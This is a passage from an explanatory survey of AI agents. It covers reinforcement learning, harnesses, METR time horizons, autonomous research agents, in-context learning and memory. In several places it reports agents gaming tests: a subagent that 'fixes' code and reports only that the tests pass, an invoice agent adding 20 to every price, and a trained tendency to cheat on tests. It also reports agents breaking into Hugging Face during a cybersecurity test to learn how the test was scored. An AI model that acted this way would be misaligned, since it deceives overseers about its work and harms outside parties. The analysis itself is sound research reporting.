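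Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, also found that training mainly changed which existing methods a model used. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the model that knew both methods learned which to use and scored at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50 to 60%, and no new method appeared.

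The case for new abilities rests on combining old ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tried this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu first taught a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do each operation almost perfectly, then used reinforcement learning on sequences that mixed them:

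| Teaching before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

In the first row, the model never produced a complete solution, so training had nothing to reward. In the second, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries (pass@64) also rose, from 18% to 48%, so the model was not just more reliable on problems it could already solve. In one exception, a Gemma model taught only the separate operations solved just 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, but those few successes were enough for reinforcement learning to raise its score on new problems from 0% to 47.6%. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same dependence on a starting ability with longer chains of text operations. Models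 scored below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, but about 50 to 61% when first trained on worked examples of combined operations.

How well models combine skills this way varies by subject. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained to write simulations of moving objects succeeded on 60 to 70% of unseen combinations of skills, but almost never on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) found that in mathematics, models usually failed even to combine two skills they had mastered separately.

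Agents may be a different case, because each result gives them information that the base model didn't have at the start. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. Given 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77 and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A third model, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems, solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and the base model solved one that it didn't, so the gain could easily be chance. The evidence that it beats the imitation-trained model is firmer, at nine questions to one.

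*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents beat their base models even with many attempts, but that their individual actions were no better on average. In a coding task, the trained model's next step was the better one in only 46.8% of situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, that figure rose to 67.3%, and the trained model went on to finish the task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. The agents had learned in training to recover from mistakes, an ability the agents of 2023 lacked. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, the trained agents' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

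This result also explains why both sides of the dispute can be right. Zhu and colleagues found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's individual actions, but far lower probability to its complete runs than the trained model did. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the base model chooses each correctly half the time. It can do every step, but it would complete the whole run only about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the chance of getting each step right to 95%, the model succeeds about one time in five. One can then say that training brought out an ability the base model already had, although that ability was too unreliable to use before.

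The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can build combinations that the base model almost never produces, as long as some attempts earn a reward. Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters and fairly short training, so we can't tell from them how much the largest systems have gained from reinforcement learning.

### Subagents and teams

A harness can also offer the model a tool that starts another agent, as coding products in 2026 commonly do. If the invoicing program has 40 failing tests in four unrelated parts, the main agent can write four tool calls, each with instructions for one part. The harness then starts four subagents, each with its own context window and often with the same weights. They work in parallel, and each returns a short report, which enters the main agent's context like any other tool result.

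The arrangement saves time and keeps thousands of lines of test output out of the main context, but it makes the main agent rely on the subagents' reports. If a subagent "fixes" its part as attempt 4 did and reports only that the tests pass, the main agent won't detect the problem unless it checks the code.

Other teams divide the work by role. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which several models have different roles or goals and exchange messages. One agent might write code while another checks it for faults. Reid and colleagues describe organisations that run whole teams of agents internally, for example to process insurance claims, and agents that are starting to deal with agents from other organisations. When one company controls every agent, it can inspect and stop the whole team. It can no longer do so when its agent negotiates with a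 supplier's agent, and the exchange can then cause failures that neither company could prevent alone.

### What is in the weights and what is in the harness

One way to test whether an agent's abilities come from its model or its harness is to change one and keep the other. *WebOperator* (2025) lists GPT-4's scores on the WebArena tasks as 15.0% in one harness and 35.5% in another. The better harness more than doubled the score, though it was still less than half the human score. Zhu and colleagues instead changed the model's weights and kept the loop, and the agents recovered from more mistakes.

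The properties that make a system more or less of an agent have different sources. Initiative comes mostly from the harness, as it did in the invoice loop, and the harness also determines what the agent can access. Choosing actions by their likely consequences and trying another method after a failure depend mainly on the weights. Persistence depends on both, because the model must keep working toward the goal in its context window and the harness must allow it enough steps. The user usually supplies the final goal, although training also leaves general tendencies in the weights, such as a preference for whatever makes tests pass.

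The division matters to anyone who wants to control an agent. A company can stop an agent from sending email within a minute by removing its email tool, unless another of its tools can also send email. A tendency to cheat on tests is harder to remove, because it is spread across billions of weights and stays with the model in every harness.

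## How far do current systems act on their own?

Language models can act for hours or even days when a harness connects them to tools, so the claim that they cannot act is false of many systems in use. How reliably they work without help varies widely, from most reliable when a program can check the result to least reliable when the work requires judging what is worth doing.

### Working without a fresh question

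An oracle stops after each answer and waits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a research question, a computer with internet access, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and six days. After that single request, the agent worked for most of the six days with no human help. It wrote code, ran experiments, sent drafts to AI reviewers and produced a paper, though the paper was poor for reasons discussed later.

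Agents also do a lot of unsupervised work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day that a person worked. At that ratio, researchers could hardly type a new request before every step. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

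### How METR measures a time horizon

Sticking to a goal is harder when the task is long and the first attempts fail. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's three-step method for estimating it.

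1. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. It connects a model to a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs that earned the score by a trick, as the invoice agent did when it added 20 to every price.
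3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, a 50% chance on an 8-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which in this example is only 2 hours.

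A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are and is a poor guide to how long the agent runs, because agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

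METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. An agent that ignored the results of its actions would almost never finish such a task. Success on long tasks is therefore good evidence that an agent chooses its actions based on their results and tries something else when they fail.

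*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published by METR in November 2026, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply them by ten in a year. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three ordinary working days.

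### How far to trust the 27 hours

METR needed harder tasks because models could complete almost all of the old ones. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates had also become uncertain. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the lengths of the longest tasks are more often guesses, because fewer people have completed them.

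Errors in the human times make the length of the horizons less certain than the speed at which they are growing. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting these errors might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With errors up to that size, the true figure behind "27 hours" could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

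Some doublings of the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct, so Fithian's correction does little to explain away the recent gains, which are all on longer tasks.

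METR stresses that its choice of tasks limits what its results show. The tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and need no knowledge of a particular company or its customers. METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

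For the November report, METR added some tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. None of the designs was useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Delegated work at OpenAI

The work people actually delegate to agents offers a check on these figures, because nobody designed it to be easy to score. The second OpenAI study in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often agents finished research tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

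Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This may be partly because monitoring a run mostly means noticing when familiar measurements go wrong, while new code has to work with a large existing system.

If agents complete slightly under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work is probably about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison for the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam extrapolated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, and they were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal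 data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces.

Part of this gap is expected, given METR's own caveats. An OpenAI researcher who could do a job in three hours may know the code very well, while a newcomer might need several days. METR times people who are new to the task, so it would count the job as much longer. Researchers may also delegate some tasks that turn out to be impossible, whereas METR designs its tasks to be fair to the agent. Naam answers the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum. Neither point is much help to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with ordinary work. Ordinary work also depends on unwritten knowledge, so OpenAI's lower figure is the better guide to it.

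OpenAI's agents also work within plans that people make. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

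### When nobody can check the answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could take over some of that judgment. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper and asked it to write a publishable paper of its own. The teams reviewed the agent's papers as they would for the conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

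The agents did all the engineering. They also understood the questions and began with ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use what was left.

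The runs also tested how well the agents kept to a goal through obstacles. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither changed its basic approach after that. They sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times, and their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the problems that the human researchers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued as before. They also lost track of explicit instructions, including the paper's length limit.

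An agent repairing software can tell that a repair has failed because the test still fails, so it tries another. A research agent gets no such signal when it has chosen a bad question or too little data. The agents in this study reversed small decisions, but they did not abandon a plan that had already taken days of work, which persistence can also require.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred the methods they had chosen themselves. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the results probably aren't specific to one model or its software.

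Agents do better when they can improve a single number by trial and error. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. When Prime Intellect later ran such tests without internet access, stronger models chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results more carefully. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

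Together these studies suggest that the models of mid-2026 could carry out research but were poor at directing it. The studies covered particular models in one field, and OpenAI's figures doubled in seven months, so the finding may not hold for long.

### Pursuing ends that nobody assigned

All of these agents worked on goals that people had given them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in its August investigation that the agents seemed to be searching mainly for information about how the test was scored, and less for answers to steal.

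Nobody had assigned that end, and the consequences were serious enough that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It is less clear whether the agents had set their own goal. Knowing how a test is scored is mainly useful for scoring well, an aim that came from the test itself and that training to reward high scores would strengthen. On this reading, the agents chose a step towards a goal that people had given them.

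The distinction affects how to prevent further break-ins, though it matters little to the victims. If agents cause harm by pursuing an assigned goal in ways nobody considered, developers can try to specify the task better, restrict the agents' access, or stop rewarding results obtained this way. A system with unrelated goals of its own, however, might cause harm whatever task it had.

### Agents with nothing to do

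A more direct way to look for such goals is to run an agent without giving it a task. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a continuous loop that stored their notes and fed their output back to them. In 18 runs, the agents settled into three kinds of activity. Some took on projects and worked on them over many rounds, some studied their own thinking, and some wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature.

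The choice depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same kind of thing in every run. Since all six ran in the same loop, the differences between them must come mostly from their weights, which are the result of training. A model trained intensively to complete tasks may well invent a task when nobody gives it one.

The loop also influenced the agents' behavior, because an agent without a task still has a prompt. The prompt describes the agent's situation and tools, and as the run goes on, more and more of it is the model's own earlier writing. Once the prompt is mostly the model's own reflections, the model has little else to continue, so it continues those, as a model fresh from pretraining would. A passing remark about consciousness in an early round could therefore become the subject of all the later ones.

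Anthropic had seen something similar in its own tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. The setting differed from Szeider's, since each copy was answering the other and neither had a store of notes. The similar themes in both settings suggest that the weights contain a general tendency to write about these subjects when no task provides another.

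These activities may count as the agents' own goals even though they come from training, just as people's goals are their own even when they come from upbringing. A stricter test is whether a particular aim survives changes in the circumstances that produced it. For example, an agent that starts designing an algorithm would pass if it returned to that project after someone reworded the prompt, deleted its notes or made the work harder. Szeider's results show that a model can have a stable preference for a kind of activity, which is weaker than a commitment to a particular project. There is little evidence so far that models have such commitments.

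### What the model supplies and what needs a harness

Of the four properties that make a system more or less of an agent, only one is clearly present in a model without a harness: it selects actions by their consequences, though only when giving advice. If a manager asks a chatbot how to get an invoice paid and adds that the last demand letter lost the company a customer, a good model will compare the consequences described to it and recommend something gentler. With a harness, a model can also respond to the consequences of what it has just done.

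| Property | Model in a plain chat | Model in a harness, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without a fresh question | No | Yes, sometimes for days |
| Selects by consequences | In its advice | Yes, most reliably when results are checkable |
| Keeps a goal through obstacles | Only while the user keeps asking | Often in software work, but poorly in open-ended research |
| Sets its own goals | No | Disputed |

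The dispute about the last property is partly about evidence and partly about what should count as having it. Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to maintain its own existence, so they would not count a self-chosen project, however long it lasted. Under Dennett's looser standard, the project could count as a goal if the agent kept returning to it. More runs in which agents are given no task could show whether they keep returning to their projects, but not which standard is right.

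## Can a model learn while its weights stay fixed?

An agent's weights stay fixed even when it works on one request for six days, so what it finds out on the first day can affect its work on the sixth only as text. Whether the agent gets better at its job depends on how much the model can learn from text in its context window and how long that text remains available.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

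This ability became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) inserted a random symbol or space between the letters of common words, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked the model for the original word. With its weights unchanged throughout, GPT-3 got 8.3% of the words right when given only an instruction, 45.4% with one worked example in the prompt, and 67.2% with 100 examples.

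Brown and colleagues also defined invented words and asked GPT-3 to use them in sentences. For "screeg", defined as to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote that people "screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward but fits. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did. But GPT-3 still failed at some tasks. Even after 100 examples, it could hardly ever restore a word spelled backwards, perhaps because it receives text as tokens and not as letters.

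### Copying a pattern

GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks that move information between tokens through "attention". An attention head, one of many such units in each layer, scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one and collects information from them in proportion to the scores. The weights fix how the head calculates the scores, but the scores depend on the text, so the network can respond to something new while its weights stay fixed.

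Two heads working together can repeat a pattern that has occurred only once. Suppose an email mentions a customer, Zelk Parvo, whose name never appeared in the training data, and the text later reaches "Zelk" again. If each name is one token, the following happens:

1. At the first mention, a head in an early layer attaches to "Parvo" the information that "Zelk" came just before it.
2. At the second "Zelk", a head in a later layer searches for a token that had "Zelk" before it, and finds "Parvo".
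3. The later head raises the probability of "Parvo" as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It works even on repeated strings of random tokens, so it can't depend on a stored table of which words usually follow which. The model learned to copy during pretraining, but it got the name from the email. Induction heads also seem to help when the earlier passage only resembles the current one.

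Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early and abruptly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changes to the network's design that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when this improvement came, and removing the heads from small models took away much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported that disabling 1% of a model's induction heads substantially reduced its learning from examples. Induction heads clearly matter, but they may not account for most of what large models learn in context.

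### A training step inside the network

Copying doesn't explain how a model could find a numerical rule and apply it to a new number. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the number paired with 3.

An ordinary program could fit the rule y = wx by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. It starts with w = 0 and changes w in the direction that reduces the error. Each example contributes its error multiplied by its input, so with a step size of 0.2 the change is

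Δw = 0.2 × [(2 − 0) × 1 + (4 − 0) × 2] = 0.2 × 10 = 2.

The program now has w = 2, and it predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention head can reach the same answer without ever calculating w. It compares the new input, 3, with each earlier input by multiplying the two, and uses the result to decide how much that example's output should count:

0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6.

The two calculations use the same numbers, but gradient descent adds up the examples and then multiplies by 3, while the attention head multiplies by 3 before adding. The 0.2 is part of the head's fixed weights, and the pairs come from the context.

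A step size of 0.2 happens to reach the exact answer in one step. With 0.1, the first step gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. A second attention layer can take another step from the remaining errors, which gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and a third layer brings the prediction to 5.25. A deep network can therefore carry out several steps of training while it reads a single prompt.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of linear attention can do this. Linear attention leaves out the operation that normally turns a head's scores into proportions. They then trained small models on regression problems of this kind, with a newly drawn rule each time, to see whether training would find the same solution. The predictions of a trained single layer almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, and its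 weights matched the constructed ones after rescaling. Models with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, because they had also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up the fitting.

Von Oswald and colleagues say that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, give several reasons to doubt that full language models learn in context by gradient descent. The small models trained only on sequences of examples, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. At the size of Meta's LLaMA model, the construction would need more than 99.99% of certain weights to be zero, which is far from true of the real weights. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language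 models often answer differently when the examples in a prompt are rearranged. Shen and colleagues also found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed LLaMA's output probabilities in different ways.

Their tests are evidence against an exact match, but large models may do something that only roughly resembles gradient descent. The result for small models still refutes one argument for the oracle view, that a network with frozen parameters cannot learn even in principle. The argument fails because frozen weights can contain a learning procedure that runs on whatever the context supplies.

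### Working out which task this is

A rival account starts from what pretraining rewards. Training text includes price lists, exam answers, bilingual menus and much else, and a model predicts the next token better if it can tell which kind of text it is reading. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that in-context learning is an inference of this sort. The examples in a prompt are evidence about which of the tasks from pretraining the model now faces. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

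p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, task) × p(task | context), summed over all tasks.

Suppose a model was trained on two tasks, tripling and squaring numbers, and tripling was four times as common. It therefore starts by giving tripling a probability of 80% and squaring 20%. Suppose also that a text about either task gives the right answer 90% of the time and any particular wrong answer 1% of the time. The example "3 → 9" fits both tasks equally well, so the probabilities don't change. The example "2 → 4" fits only squaring. Tripling now has a score of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and squaring has 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which makes squaring about 96% likely. Given "5 →", the model will probably continue with 25. Solomonoff's ideal predictor does the same with every possible computer program in place of the two tasks.

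This account explains why accuracy sometimes fell when Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the inputs of examples in a prompt while keeping each a correct example of the same task. "2 → 4" is a correct example of squaring, but it fits doubling equally well. It could mislead the model above if pretraining had also included doubling, and more often than squaring.

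As with gradient descent, the proof covers an artificial case, an ideal predictor trained on sequences from a mixture of simple random processes. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is not a theorem about ordinary prompts. The two accounts may also be compatible, because the Bayesian one describes the prediction a model should make and the gradient-descent one describes a calculation that might produce it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats them as complementary.

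The Bayesian account also implies that scaling can reduce only part of a model's error. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides that error into two parts. One is the gap between the model and an ideal predictor, which better pretraining can close. The other is uncertainty about the task itself, which doesn't depend on the model and shrinks only as the context grows. However large a model is, it can't determine that a particular client wants an order number on every invoice until something in the context indicates it.

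### Is this only finding old abilities?

If examples only help a model recognize a task it already knows, a critic can say that it learns nothing new. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the Bayesian account this way, as "skill recognition". Brown and colleagues had raised the same doubt about GPT-3. They thought it must have learned to translate during pretraining, but probably learned from the prompt how to remove symbols from words and how to use invented words.

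One way to test the objection is to give a model examples that contradict what it learned in pretraining. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind did this in a study of "many-shot" learning, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the context window. They asked a Gemini model to label the sentiment of sentences, but switched the labels in the examples. The model tended to keep to the labels' usual meanings when it was given a few examples, but followed the switched labels when it was given many. If it had only recognised a familiar task, it would have kept using the labels in the usual way.

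*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested whether labels matter, using a small transformer trained on an artificial classification task. The model scored 78.3% when the examples had the right labels and 49.6%, no better than guessing, when the researchers shuffled the labels. The inputs alone didn't help, so the model must have been using the link between each input and its label.

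Learning a language is a more demanding case, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) counts as in-context learning. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, after reading a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Its translations were about as good as those of a person who had studied the same material. Other researchers later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences and very little from the grammar explanations, so the model learned some Kalamang from its context, but more by following examples than by applying stated rules.

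More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules by trying things. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. It carries what it discovers about a game into later moves through its context. The score doesn't show how much training on other games had helped it explore new ones efficiently.

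The objection is weaker than it looks, because finding the right task can be a large part of learning. The small regression models were given a new rule each time. They only had to find the right value of w within a family of rules used in training, but that family was infinite, and most people would say that someone who worked out w from two examples had learned the rule. The employee who learns about one client's order numbers already knows what invoices and order numbers are. Brown and colleagues remark that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either. The objection is strongest for tasks unlike anything in training, as reversed words may have been for GPT-3. We need experiments to find out how many such tasks remain for current models, because the theories don't settle it.

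### When the window fills up

OpenAI now tests its models on texts of up to a million tokens, but an agent that works for days can fill even a window that large. A common remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise its work so far and then starts a new window with the summary instead of the full history. A simpler method, which *LOCA-bench* (2026) calls context editing, removes old material by fixed rules.

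An agent can also keep notes in files, as with the correction about order numbers. *LOCA-bench* describes tools that let the model create, read, update and delete these files. An agent may write more notes than the window can hold, so the harness picks out the relevant ones by matching words or by similarity of meaning, a step called retrieval.

OpenAI combined several of these methods in the version of Codex, its coding product, released with GPT-6 Astra. Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next, so the harness doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into a single summary. Astra can also search the earlier windows, for example to find the original output of a test from the previous day if it didn't write down the result. The feature was experimental at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

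### How stored knowledge goes wrong

Compaction loses detail. OpenAI gives the example of a summary that omits why a repair failed, so the agent may try the same repair again. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

An agent that rewrites all its notes after each task can also lose most of them at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent in *Agentic Context Engineering*. After 60 rewrites, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep notes as a list of separate items, so that no single rewrite can erase everything. One copy of the model does a task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third turns the lessons into short entries,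 which ordinary software adds to the list.

Searchable records protect against this kind of loss only if the model searches them. If an agent's context window doesn't show that it ruled out a repair, it has little reason to check whether it did. A search can also miss the relevant record. If the note about order numbers is filed under the client's company name and the manager asks for "the usual invoice for Anna", the software may not connect the two.

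Other notes are accurate when the model writes them but become false later. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, describes a user who mentions being in Singapore and, after flying home, asks for a takeaway that is still open. ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore. Its original memory feature, from 2024, saved such facts during a conversation and had no good way to update them. OpenAI has since added a background process that reviews past conversations and revises its notes. It can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

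When a date in a note passes, the calendar is enough to show that the note needs revising. A conclusion that was wrong from the start is harder to catch. Suppose an agent's connection to a test server fails once, and it writes "The test server doesn't work." In every later session, the agent reads the note and avoids the server, so it never gets evidence that the note is wrong. Zhang and colleagues attach counters to each note that record how often it helped or did harm, but these counts are unreliable if the feedback is poor. On one task, labelling items in financial documents, their agent did worse with notes than without them when it had no correct answers to check its work against.

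Keeping everything in the context window avoids most of these problems, but long contexts create others. *GenericAgent* (2026) notes that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text than from near the beginning or end, and that irrelevant material competes with what matters. The best models have become much better at retrieval. On a test that asks for a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, according to OpenAI. But such a test tells the model what to find, while an agent at work has to recognise without a prompt that an instruction from two days ago applies to what it is doing now. The research agents that overlooked their paper's length limit failed at something like this.

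All these methods are also limited by storing only text, and better upkeep can't change that. A client's preference fits in a sentence, and a repair fits in a few lines of code. But AlphaGo's judgment of Go positions came from millions of adjustments to its weights, and it is hard to imagine written notes that could have replaced them.

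## Can a deployed model keep learning by changing its weights?

Researchers can update a language model's weights with new experience, and in small models some methods preserve most of what the model already knew. Developers normally fix the weights before release, which keeps the model the same as the one they tested and lets them serve every customer with one set of weights. Changing the weights could give a model skills that can't be written down in notes, but it can also damage the skills it already has.

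### How new learning overwrites old

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It can happen in a model with only three weights, a, b and s. Suppose the model outputs the number of days a client has to pay an invoice. Its output is a + s for client A and b + s for client B, so the two tasks share s. All three weights start at zero.

1. Client A has 30 days. Gradient descent raises a and s equally, because they affect the answer equally, and stops when both reach 15. The model now answers 30 for A.
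2. Client B has 5 days. The model answers b + s = 0 + 15 = 15, which is 10 too high. Training on B alone lowers b and s by 5 each, to −5 and 10, and the model now answers 5 for B.
3. The answer for A has become a + s = 15 + 10 = 25, although nothing about client A has changed.

The model could get both answers right with a = 15, s = 15 and b = −10, but step 2 trained it only to reduce the error on B.

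One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which researchers call replay. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that the amount of old material grows with the model's experience. Another remedy is to freeze s, which protects client A's answer while still letting b learn B's terms. But if the company later gives every client five extra days, s is the natural weight to change, and a model with s frozen has to learn the new rule separately for each client. This is the trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones.

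A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, even when its weights aren't frozen. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) found that this can happen to networks trained on sequences of image-recognition tasks, across many network designs and training methods. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting, which makes a network worse at old tasks, and either can happen alone. Penalising large weights reduced the problem considerably, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights.

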